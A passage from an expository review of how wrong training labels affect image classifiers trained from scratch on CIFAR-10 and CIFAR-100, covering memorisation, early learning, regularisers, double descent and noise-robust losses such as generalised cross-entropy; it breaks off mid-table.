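# Label noise in image classifiers trained from scratch, and how training-time regularisers change its effect

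## Label noise, training from scratch and the regularisers involved

Label noise means wrong labels in a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". It is common because careful labelling is expensive, and people who build datasets often use cheaper sources, such as crowd workers, search-engine results or the text around a picture on a web page. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) put the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5% in their survey of the field, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*.

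A large neural network can fit wrong labels one by one, and it then does worse on new images. To address this, researchers have developed noise-robust methods, which are losses or training procedures designed to tolerate wrong labels. Ordinary training also includes regularisers, which limit overfitting whether or not any labels are wrong. Many published methods combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which is responsible for any improvement.

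### How a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier computes a score for each of C classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for an image with label y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set small. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of images, computes how the batch's loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and most experiments on label noise run for 100 to 300 epochs.

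The loss formula is the same for wrong and correct labels. A cat image labelled "dog" adds least to the loss when the network gives "dog" a probability of 1, so the gradient pushes the network towards that prediction. Networks still fit most correct labels first, a phase known as early learning, and only later memorise the wrong ones, which no general pattern supports.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain colour photographs only 32 pixels square. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has one hundred, so a CIFAR-100 class has just 500 training examples. Experimenters corrupt only the training labels. Test accuracy can rise and then fall as the network memorises those labels, so papers often give two figures. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) defines "best" as the highest test accuracy at any epoch and "last"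 as the average over the final ten epochs. For plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, with labels flipped between similar classes, it reports 85.0% for best and 72.3% for last. The best figure overstates the performance of a method whose accuracy collapses late in training, and finding the best epoch requires clean labels.

### What training from scratch excludes

Training from scratch starts from random weights. The common alternative is pretraining, where a network first learns from a large image dataset such as ImageNet and then trains on the dataset of interest. Pretraining would confound an experiment on regularisers, because it changes the effect of wrong labels by itself. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) averaged test error over noise levels from 0 to 100%. Pretraining on shrunken ImageNet pictures cut this average from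 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100.

Some of that gain may come from the schedule. The pretrained networks trained for ten epochs at a low learning rate and the others for a hundred at a high one, which gave the others far more time to memorise. But Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, also found a gap when supervised training lasted only ten epochs. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy was 89.4% starting from ImageNet weights and 83.3% starting from random ones, a gap of 6 points. With 60% of labels wrong, the gap was more than 14 points (74.0% to 59.5%). Their proposed method, pretraining on the CIFAR images without labels, did better still at that noise level (77.5%). It uses no outside data, but the supervised stage no longer starts from random weights, so it does not count as training from scratch either.

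*Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (2021) points out that many ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR's, but this overlap cannot fully explain why ImageNet pretraining helps with label noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 before pretraining, the average error was 14.5%, no worse than with them included.

Pretraining can change whether a noise-robust method helps or hurts. Forward correction estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class and adjusts the loss to match. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, it lowered average error from 55.4% to 52.6% for networks trained from scratch but raised it from 39.1% to 42.8% for pretrained ones. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found a related problem with medical images. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a small classifier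 on top, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped by 53% to 61%, which weakens any method that treats a small loss as the sign of a correct label. The same caution applies to Clothing1M, a popular benchmark of a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, because the DivideMix experiments on it, following earlier work, start from ImageNet weights.

### Kinds of label noise

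A transition matrix describes how labels go wrong. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image whose true class is i carries the label j, so each row sums to one. With three classes and a nominal rate of 30%, two common patterns look like this:

| True class | Symmetric: cat | dog | truck | Asymmetric: cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
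| dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the classes, while asymmetric noise moves labels from one class to a particular other class, usually a similar one. The standard CIFAR-10 recipe, which *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) follows, relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps labels between cats and dogs. It changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so "40% asymmetric noise" leaves 20% of the training set wrong. Experimenters rarely go much higher, because past 50% most of the images labelled "cat" would be dogs, and no method could determine which name belongs to which animal. On CIFAR-100, the flips stay within the dataset's 20 groups of five related classes, though papers differ on which class is relabelled as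 which.

Both patterns give every image in a class the same chance of being mislabelled. Under instance-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the image itself, so every image has its own row of probabilities, as *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes it. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) supports this model on the grounds that ambiguous or degraded images are more likely to be mislabelled. Human errors, such as those in the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N datasets, are the obvious real example.

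### Two meanings of "80% noise"

Symmetric noise has two definitions. In the first, each selected label is replaced with one of the other classes, so it is always wrong. In the second, the replacement is drawn from all the classes, so it is sometimes the true label. *NLNL* (2019) calls these *symm-exc* and *symm-inc*, for excluding and including the true label.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives a formula for the share of labels that are actually wrong at a nominal noise rate p. If a fraction p of labels is redrawn from all C classes, that share is η = (C − 1)p/C. With ten classes, a nominal 80% therefore leaves 72% of labels wrong, and a nominal 50% leaves 45%. The difference is much smaller with a hundred classes, where a nominal 80% leaves 79.2% wrong.

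The eight-point difference matters because little signal remains at this level of noise. If the true label may be redrawn, 28% of cat images are still labelled "cat" and 8% carry each of the other nine labels, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If it may not, the figures are 20% and 8.9%, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. Li and colleagues tested DivideMix both ways on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80% noise, and it reached 93.2% accuracy when the true label could be redrawn and 79.8% when it could not. On CIFAR-100, where the two definitions give nearly the same noise rate, the results were 60.2% and 60.0%.

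A paper's description of its label noise does not always match its matrix or formula. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a randomly chosen incorrect class, but their matrix allows the true one. In *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), the text includes the true label and the formula leaves it out. Where a paper prints the matrix, it is better evidence than the wording.

### The ordinary regularisers

Some regularisers act on the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, which discourages large values. A learning-rate schedule shortens the steps during training; for the DivideMix networks, the rate starts at 0.02 and drops to a tenth of that halfway through. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights move only slightly towards the current ones at each step, and uses this steadier copy for prediction. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)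 is meant to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) describes a form of SAM that minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. In practice, SAM takes the gradient at weights shifted to raise the loss.

Data augmentation changes the training images. Weak augmentation uses random crops and flips, which shift an image by a few pixels or mirror it, so the network seldom sees exactly the same input twice. AutoAugment, a form of strong augmentation, applies heavier changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, in combinations chosen by an automated search.

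Other techniques alter the label as well. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% one image and 30% another has a target split 70 to 30. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the target between their labels according to the area each image covers. Label smoothing doesn't change the image, but moves a little of the target probability from the given class to all the others. With any of these techniques, a wrong label seldom receives the full target probability.

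In their survey, Song and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, using augmentation, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers). Its test accuracy still fell well short of that of the same network trained on clean labels. They conclude that popular regularisers alone do not solve the problem. However, they did not include weight averaging or SAM, and we cannot tell from the remaining gap how much the regularisers had already narrowed it.

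### Interaction and the ceiling on accuracy

When two techniques each improve a network's score, their interaction is the gain from using both minus the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a network scores 60%, one technique raises it to 70% and another raises it to 68%. The separate gains sum to 18 points. If using both raises the score to 82%, the interaction is +4 points; if it raises the score to 74%, the interaction is −4 points, and their effects partly overlap.

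The CIFAR-100 errors that Hendrycks and colleagues measured give an example of an interaction, here between forward correction and pretraining. Forward correction alone removed 2.8 points of error and pretraining alone removed 16.3, which sum to 19.1. Together they removed 12.6, so the interaction is −6.5. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the combined run used ten times the learning rate of the run with pretraining alone. An interaction is also calculated from four measurements. If each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the interaction has a standard deviation of one point, so small values mean little without repeated runs.

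Gains in percentage points shrink as a method nears the accuracy ceiling. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and it seldom passes what the same network reaches on clean labels. If baseline accuracy is 80% and two techniques each remove 60% of the errors that remain, either one alone gives 92%. Together they leave 40% of 40% of the original errors, which gives 96.8%. The combined gain is 7.2 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction is −7.2 points even though each technique still removes 60% of the remaining errors.

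Relative error reduction, the share of errors that a technique removes, avoids this mistake. It can also reverse a ranking. Pretraining reduced error by more percentage points on CIFAR-100 (16.3) than on CIFAR-10 (12.8), but it removed a smaller share of the error on CIFAR-100 (29%) than on CIFAR-10 (45%). Forward correction still helped less after pretraining when measured this way. On CIFAR-10 it removed 11% of the error when training from scratch and about 1% after pretraining, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced error when training from scratch but increased it after pretraining.

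### Fresh label noise as a regulariser

Other researchers use "label noise" to mean a few random errors added to correct labels during training, with new errors drawn at every step. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed this to reduce overfitting. With only 600 training images of handwritten digits, the method cut a small network's test error from 10.92% to 6.38%. On CIFAR-10, noise rates of 10% or 20% helped, while 50% slowed training and gave lower accuracy than either.

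Damian and colleagues explained why such noise can help. Once a network fits every training label perfectly, the gradients vanish and SGD stops, even if the solution generalises badly. Label errors redrawn at each step keep the weights moving, and they proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the weights drift towards flatter regions of the loss. This drift strengthens with the learning rate and the variance of the noise, and weakens with larger batches. They tested this on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or weight decay, starting from two networks that fitted the training set perfectly but scored only 76% and 48% on the test set. With 20% of labels flipped afresh at each step, the first network matched the test accuracy of normal SGD training and the second came within 1 point of it.

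More recently, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, measured a gain of about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 when training from random initialisation. They too used no weight decay, so the gain might be smaller with the usual regularisers.

These benefits do not carry over to errors fixed before training. With fresh noise at 20%, every image still has its correct label about four times out of five, whereas with fixed noise at the same rate, one image in five has the same wrong label every time, and the network can memorise it.

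## A standard network trained on corrupted CIFAR labels

### One training run from start to finish

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu et al. (2020) trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. In the early epochs, the network learned to predict the true classes even for many of the wrongly labelled images, for example predicting "cat" for a cat labelled "truck". Later, its predictions on those images switched to the wrong labels.

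Training does not settle at the early stage because the loss is still far above zero. Suppose the network can identify the true class of every image but not which labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other classes. Its average loss is then lowest when it gives the true class a probability of 60%, the share of labels that are correct, and each of the others 4.4%. That loss is 1.55, and to lower it further the network has to learn which images carry which wrong labels.

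Memorisation is usually measured as the share of mislabelled training images for which the network predicts the wrong label given in the training data. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, point out that this share is above zero even without memorisation, since a network that confuses some cats with dogs will match some wrong "dog" labels by chance. They also measured how much information the predictions contain about the given label once the true class is known. In 89 runs with a small fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this information rose with memorisation on the training set. It stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn errors, as it should, because those errors contain no pattern that a network could have learned.

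### Fitting entirely random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. They kept the training settings they used for the true labels but turned the regularisers off. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy. A small AlexNet and two fully connected networks all passed 99%. Test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then fell quickly, and training time grew only by a small constant factor. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew.

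They then turned regularisers back on:

| Network and data | Regulariser | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | weight decay | 100% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | weight decay | failed to converge |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | random crops | 99.9% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | flips and small rotations | 99.3% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | none | 95.2% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | weight decay | 87.8% |
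| Inception V3, ImageNet | weight decay and dropout | 91.2% |

Augmentation slowed memorisation. To reach these figures with crops or rotations, Zhang and colleagues had to train for more epochs and change a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They call this factor weight decay, but 0.95 is the number they multiply the learning rate by each epoch. They used dropout only in the ImageNet runs, which also started from random weights. Adding it to weight decay did not reduce the fit.

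These runs show what a network can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. When only some labels are wrong, a regulariser that merely delays memorisation can still be useful, because the network learns the correct labels in the meantime. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by varying the strength of each regulariser widely, with dropout rates up to 0.9. For each one, they compared training accuracy on random CIFAR-10 labels with validation accuracy on the real labels. Dropout was the best single regulariser at limiting accuracy on the random labels without reducing accuracy on the real ones, and it did better still when combined with training on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had used default strengths, so their results are compatible with these.

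Labels that are always wrong have a different effect from random ones. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST image one of the nine incorrect labels, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance. The network had learned which label each digit never receives, so its predictions still carried information about the true class.

### Which examples the network learns first

Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one epoch from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, while with random labels the error rate varied much less between examples. Some real images therefore fit patterns that the network learns within one epoch, whatever its starting weights.

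Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. The decision boundaries also moved closer to ordinary images during the fall. They measured this as the share of validation images whose predicted class changes after a shift in pixel values too small for a person to notice. The share rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. This suggests how memorising one training image can damage predictions on others.

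### Why correct labels dominate the gradient early

For each image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor **p** − **y**, the predicted probabilities minus the target. A confident prediction that agrees with the label makes this factor small, and one that disagrees makes it large. Take 100 images from two classes, 80 with correct labels and 20 with wrong ones, and suppose that the network gives the true class the same probability on all of them. The total push from each group is then the number of images times the size of the factor:

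| Probability of the true class | Push from 80 correct labels | Push from 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 |

Correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, so at the start of training they contribute four times as much to the gradient. As the network learns the classes, the gradient from the correct labels shrinks and the gradient from the wrong labels grows. The two balance when the predicted probability of the correct class equals the share of labels that are correct. After that, the network can lower its loss only by treating individual images differently.

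Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Their data form two clusters in p dimensions, centred at the unit vector **v** and at −**v**. Each example is one of these centres plus random variation of size σ in every dimension. They redraw a fraction Δ of the labels at random from the two classes, so about Δ/2 of all labels are wrong. The best way to separate the classes is to use only each example's component along **v**.

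The theorem covers large datasets in which σ is small enough and the ratio of dimensions to examples, p/n, lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. If 40% of the labels are redrawn, for example, p/n must be above 0.8. With probability approaching one, gradient descent has an early phase, lasting at least on the order of one divided by the step size, in which the updates point substantially towards **v**. By the end of this phase, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples, measured against their true classes, has risen from about 50% to more than 99.99%. Meanwhile, the factor **p** − **y** shrinks on average for correctly labelled examples and grows for wrongly labelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

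The proof follows the same steps as the table. At first the factor has a similar size for every example, so the gradient is close to an average over the data, which points towards **v** because most labels are correct. Once the classifier has learned **v**, the gradient turns to directions perpendicular to **v**. The random part of each example has length about σ√p, much longer than **v**, and lies mostly in those directions. With nearly as many dimensions as examples, the classifier can correct the score of each wrongly labelled example individually.

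A deep network's gradient contains the same factor, multiplied by a matrix that describes how its outputs change with its weights. Liu and colleagues measured the factor in their ResNet-34 run and saw the same change, with correct labels dominating early and wrong ones later. They based their noise-robust loss, early-learning regularisation, on this observation. However, the proof covers only two-class linear classifiers and does not establish how much test accuracy falls once the classifier has memorised the labels.

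With more than two classes, a network can predict the correct labels early in training even if they are not a majority, as long as they are the most common label within each class. This is still the case on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80% symmetric noise.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order on arithmetic tasks, where networks fitted noisy labels faster than clean ones in the first epochs. The difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong. A three-layer network trained on MNIST showed the same order. The proposed explanation is that a noisy example can have a larger effect on the update than a clean one. All these runs used full-batch training, where each step uses the entire training set, but this cannot be the whole cause, since the theorem of Liu and colleagues also assumes full batches. Early learning is therefore not universal, but the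 finding does not contradict the CIFAR results above, which used small batches.

### How far accuracy falls

*Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reprints results for plain cross-entropy from earlier papers. The table below gives the best and last accuracies under symmetric noise, in per cent. The fall in best accuracy as noise increases reflects the weaker signal in the labels, while the difference between best and last accuracy reflects memorisation. There is no run on clean labels, so the fall in best accuracy is measured from the 20% noise run.

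| Dataset | Noise rate | Best | Last | Fall in best since 20% noise | Best minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86.8 | 82.7 | – | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 7.4 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 62.0 | 61.8 | – | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 46.7 | 37.3 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 19.9 | 8.8 | 42.1 | 11.1 |
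| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 10.1 | 3.5 | 51.9 | 6.6 |

On CIFAR-10, memorisation lowers accuracy more than the weaker signal does at 50% and 80% noise. On CIFAR-100, the weaker signal has the larger effect at every noise rate where the table allows a comparison, probably because each class has fewer correct examples. At 80% noise, if a redrawn label can match the true one, a CIFAR-10 class keeps about 1,400 correctly labelled images and a CIFAR-100 class keeps about 104.

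Memorisation looks less harmful on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 partly because the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 is lower to begin with. As a share of best accuracy, the drop from memorisation at 50% noise is 27% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise the drops are 59% and 56%, and at 90% they are 61% and 65%.

The last accuracies on CIFAR-10 are also close to the share of training labels that are correct. If the true label may be redrawn, those shares are 82%, 55%, 28% and 19% at the four noise rates, and the last accuracies are 82.7%, 57.9%, 26.1% and 16.8%. A classifier that copied the label of a random training image from the right class would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct labels. The match may be partly luck, and on CIFAR-100 the last accuracies are well below these shares. But it suggests that the final CIFAR-10 networks benefit little from having many images per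 class, which would otherwise let the label errors average out.

This division of the accuracy loss is only approximate. Some memorisation happens before accuracy peaks, so the gap between best and last accuracy understates how much accuracy it removes. The best accuracy is also slightly inflated because it is the highest of many test results. The fall in best accuracy does not measure how much a network could still learn from the labels. DivideMix reaches about 93% on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80% noise, 30 points above the best epoch of plain training.

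Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. In a separate comparison, Nishi and colleagues give the CIFAR-100 baseline at 20% noise as 60.2% for best and 59.9% for last, about two points lower than in the table above. Liu and colleagues list another set of cross-entropy results for ResNet-34, with one figure per setting:

| Dataset and noise type | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
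| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 88.6 | 80.1 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 58.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 59.2 | 42.7 | – | – |

At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, their 53.8% falls between the best figure of 62.9% and the last figure of 26.1%. A single accuracy for cross-entropy at high noise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the epoch at which it was measured.

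On CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise mislabels only 20% of the training set, yet accuracy is 80.1%, compared with 87.0% for 20% symmetric noise. Asymmetric noise is more harmful because the mislabelled images in each affected class all get the same wrong label. For example, 40% of cat images are labelled "dog" and only 60% are labelled correctly.

### Network size and double descent

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit every training label, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. The peak is usually clearest when some labels are wrong. Test error can also fall, rise and fall again over the epochs of a single run.

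Arpit and colleagues suggested that more capacity could help because a larger network may be able to fit the noise without interfering with what it has learned from real data. On MNIST, their best results required larger networks with noisy data than with clean data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they saw no relationship between network size and validation accuracy.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, present evidence that memorising random labels does not always reduce accuracy. They trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, using 2,800 images of each, and added 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". The networks had roughly 1, 10 or 100 weights per training image and trained for 1,500 epochs without augmentation or weight decay. Test error on cats and dogs eventually rose in the smaller or shallower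 networks. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting all the random labels, and their error rose little afterwards.

This is an easy case because a network can memorise the automobiles without changing its predictions on cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried randomising the labels of some cats and dogs instead, and in other runs they used cross-entropy with augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. The larger networks behaved in much the same way.

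Their result shows that accuracy does not always fall late in training. It is harder to apply to the heavier noise in the CIFAR-10 table, because a random label in the two-class task is correct half the time. Randomising 20% of the cat and dog labels would therefore leave only about 10% wrong. A large network alone is also unlikely to prevent the fall. Nishi and colleagues' own experiments use an 18-layer residual network with about 11 million weights, or more than 200 per CIFAR image. If the cross-entropy results they reprint come from a similar network, that network still lost 21.5 points of accuracy after its best epoch at 50% noise.

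Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out when the late fall disappears in a simpler model, a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing a new example with every training example. In their model, a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The similarity measure has a part of strength μ₁ that picks up the shared rule and a part of strength μ⋆ that can adjust the output on one training example with almost no effect on others. Test error eventually rises only if μ₁/μ⋆ is greater than

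c(ε) = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

This threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%. Fitting every label with the same kernel can therefore be harmless at low noise but reduce accuracy at high noise. Exactly at the threshold, fitting every label gives the lowest test error of any kernel and any stopping time in the model.

The direction of the effect agrees with the CIFAR results, where memorisation does more harm as noise rises from 20% to 80%, but the size does not. In the example for which they chart the harm from training to the end, the marked levels reach only 0.4 percentage points. They also don't explain how a deep network might acquire the favourable balance between the two parts. Earlier theory, including two 2025 analyses they cite, found that shallow networks do eventually lose accuracy when they fit noisy labels.

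### Where the wrong labels lie

Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in which images are mislabelled. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) first studied an ideal classifier that knows the exact probability of each noisy label for every input. It is robust as long as the correct label remains the most likely. If symmetric noise changes a fraction ε of the labels in a dataset with c classes, each wrong class receives a share ε/(c − 1) and the true class keeps 1 − ε. These shares become equal at ε = (c − 1)/c, so the limit is 90% for ten classes. If all errors in a class go to one other class, the limit is 50%.

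Real networks lose accuracy well before 90% noise because they learn from a limited number of images and can memorise them. The 90% limit is only the point at which the correct label is no longer the most likely one.

Accuracy can fall at much lower noise rates when errors depend on the image. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. The most harmful errors relabelled examples far from any class boundary as the most plausible wrong class, which reduced accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. Errors near a boundary tend to shift it only slightly, but errors concentrated in the middle of a class can make the wrong label the most common one there and create a false boundary. This worst case is probably not typical of human mistakes, which are likely to be more common on ambiguous images.

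On CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues tested only training methods intended to reduce the effect of noise, so their results do not show what happens to plain cross-entropy. The closest method to it is mixup, which is also an ordinary regulariser. At 40% noise, with each class's errors spread over two other classes, mixup reached 86.3% accuracy if the errors depended only on the class and 78.3% if they also depended on the image's appearance. When each class's errors all went to one other class, accuracy under class-dependent noise fell from 77.8% at 40% noise to 12.3% at 60%. The predicted limit lies between these two rates. Under image-dependent noise, accuracy fell more gradually, from 76.1% to 41.8%.

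Clustered errors also weaken the protection that early learning provides. If most images of white cats carry the label "dog", the error is a pattern shared by many examples, and the gradient argument does not imply that a network will learn it later than a correct label.

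## Losses built to resist wrong labels: generalised cross-entropy and early-learning regularisation

Late in training, the cross-entropy gradient comes mostly from images whose labels differ from the network's predictions, and many of those labels are wrong. One remedy is to use a noise-robust loss. Some of these losses give less weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability. Others use an estimate of how often each class is mislabelled as another, or the network's own earlier predictions.

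### When noise leaves the best classifier unchanged

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a condition under which symmetric noise does not change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. Let K be the number of classes and L(k) the loss on an image if its label is k. They call a loss symmetric if L(1) + … + L(K) equals the same constant C for every image and prediction.

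Suppose an image of true class y gets a wrong label with probability η, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely. Its expected loss is

(1 − η) L(y) + [η/(K − 1)] × (sum of L(k) over the wrong labels).

For a symmetric loss, the sum over the wrong labels is C − L(y). Substituting this and averaging over all images gives

noisy loss = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] × clean loss + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every classifier. The factor in square brackets is positive when η < (K − 1)/K, the same limit that Oyen and colleagues give for an ideal classifier. Below that limit, the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss.

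The factor still shrinks as noise rises. With ten classes it is 0.56 at 40% noise and 0.11 at 80%, so differences between good and bad classifiers become harder to detect. Ghosh and colleagues also bounded the extra error that comes from having limited data. This bound is divided by the same factor, so at 80% noise the bound is nine times as large as with clean labels.

Guaranteeing robustness to asymmetric noise requires stronger assumptions. Within each class, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, no individual loss may exceed C/(K − 1), and the best classifier must have zero loss on clean labels. Ghosh and colleagues describe the last condition as restrictive.

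Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because the sum of −log p_k over the classes grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. Many later papers concluded that it is not robust to symmetric noise. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, point out that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. A classifier that minimises the expected cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. If the noise rate is below the same limit, the correct label is still the most likely one, so the classifier picks the right class.

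Neither result rules out memorisation, because both concern the expected loss over unlimited data. In a real training set each image has one fixed label, and a large enough network can bring either kind of loss close to zero by fitting every label. In practice, the important difference is how strongly each loss pushes the network towards the wrong labels during training.

### Mean absolute error and its slow start

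Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, which comes to 2 − 2p_y for label y. Over all K labels this sums to 2K − 2, so the loss is symmetric. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy and mean squared error on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network with dropout and weight decay. These are the test accuracies under symmetric noise, in per cent:

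| Loss | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 |
| Mean squared error | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.6 |

Mean squared error did about as well as mean absolute error, although it is not symmetric. Its sum over all K labels stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2, which suggests that a bounded loss can provide much of the benefit without exact symmetry. Ghosh and colleagues also observed that higher dropout rates made cross-entropy less sensitive to noise, so the advantage of the other losses depends partly on the regulariser.

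The drawback of mean absolute error is its weak gradient at the start of training. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the labelled class with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. For mean absolute error, the strength is p(1 − p), ignoring a constant factor of two. An untrained network gives each CIFAR-100 class a probability of about 0.01, so the push starts out roughly a hundredth as strong as with cross-entropy.

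Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Test accuracy with mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found an even larger gap with a ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-100, where mean absolute error reached 16.7% and cross-entropy 77.3%.

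### Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy lies between the two losses. For a label with predicted probability p, it is

L_q = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, half the mean absolute error. Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1), compared with −1/p for cross-entropy, so its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, this factor is 0.04 at p = 0.01, 0.20 at p = 0.1, 0.62 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.9.

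The earlier example of 80 correctly and 20 wrongly labelled images from two classes shows what this changes. The table gives the total push from each group:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy: correct | Cross-entropy: wrong | Generalised, q = 0.7: correct | Generalised, q = 0.7: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 24.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

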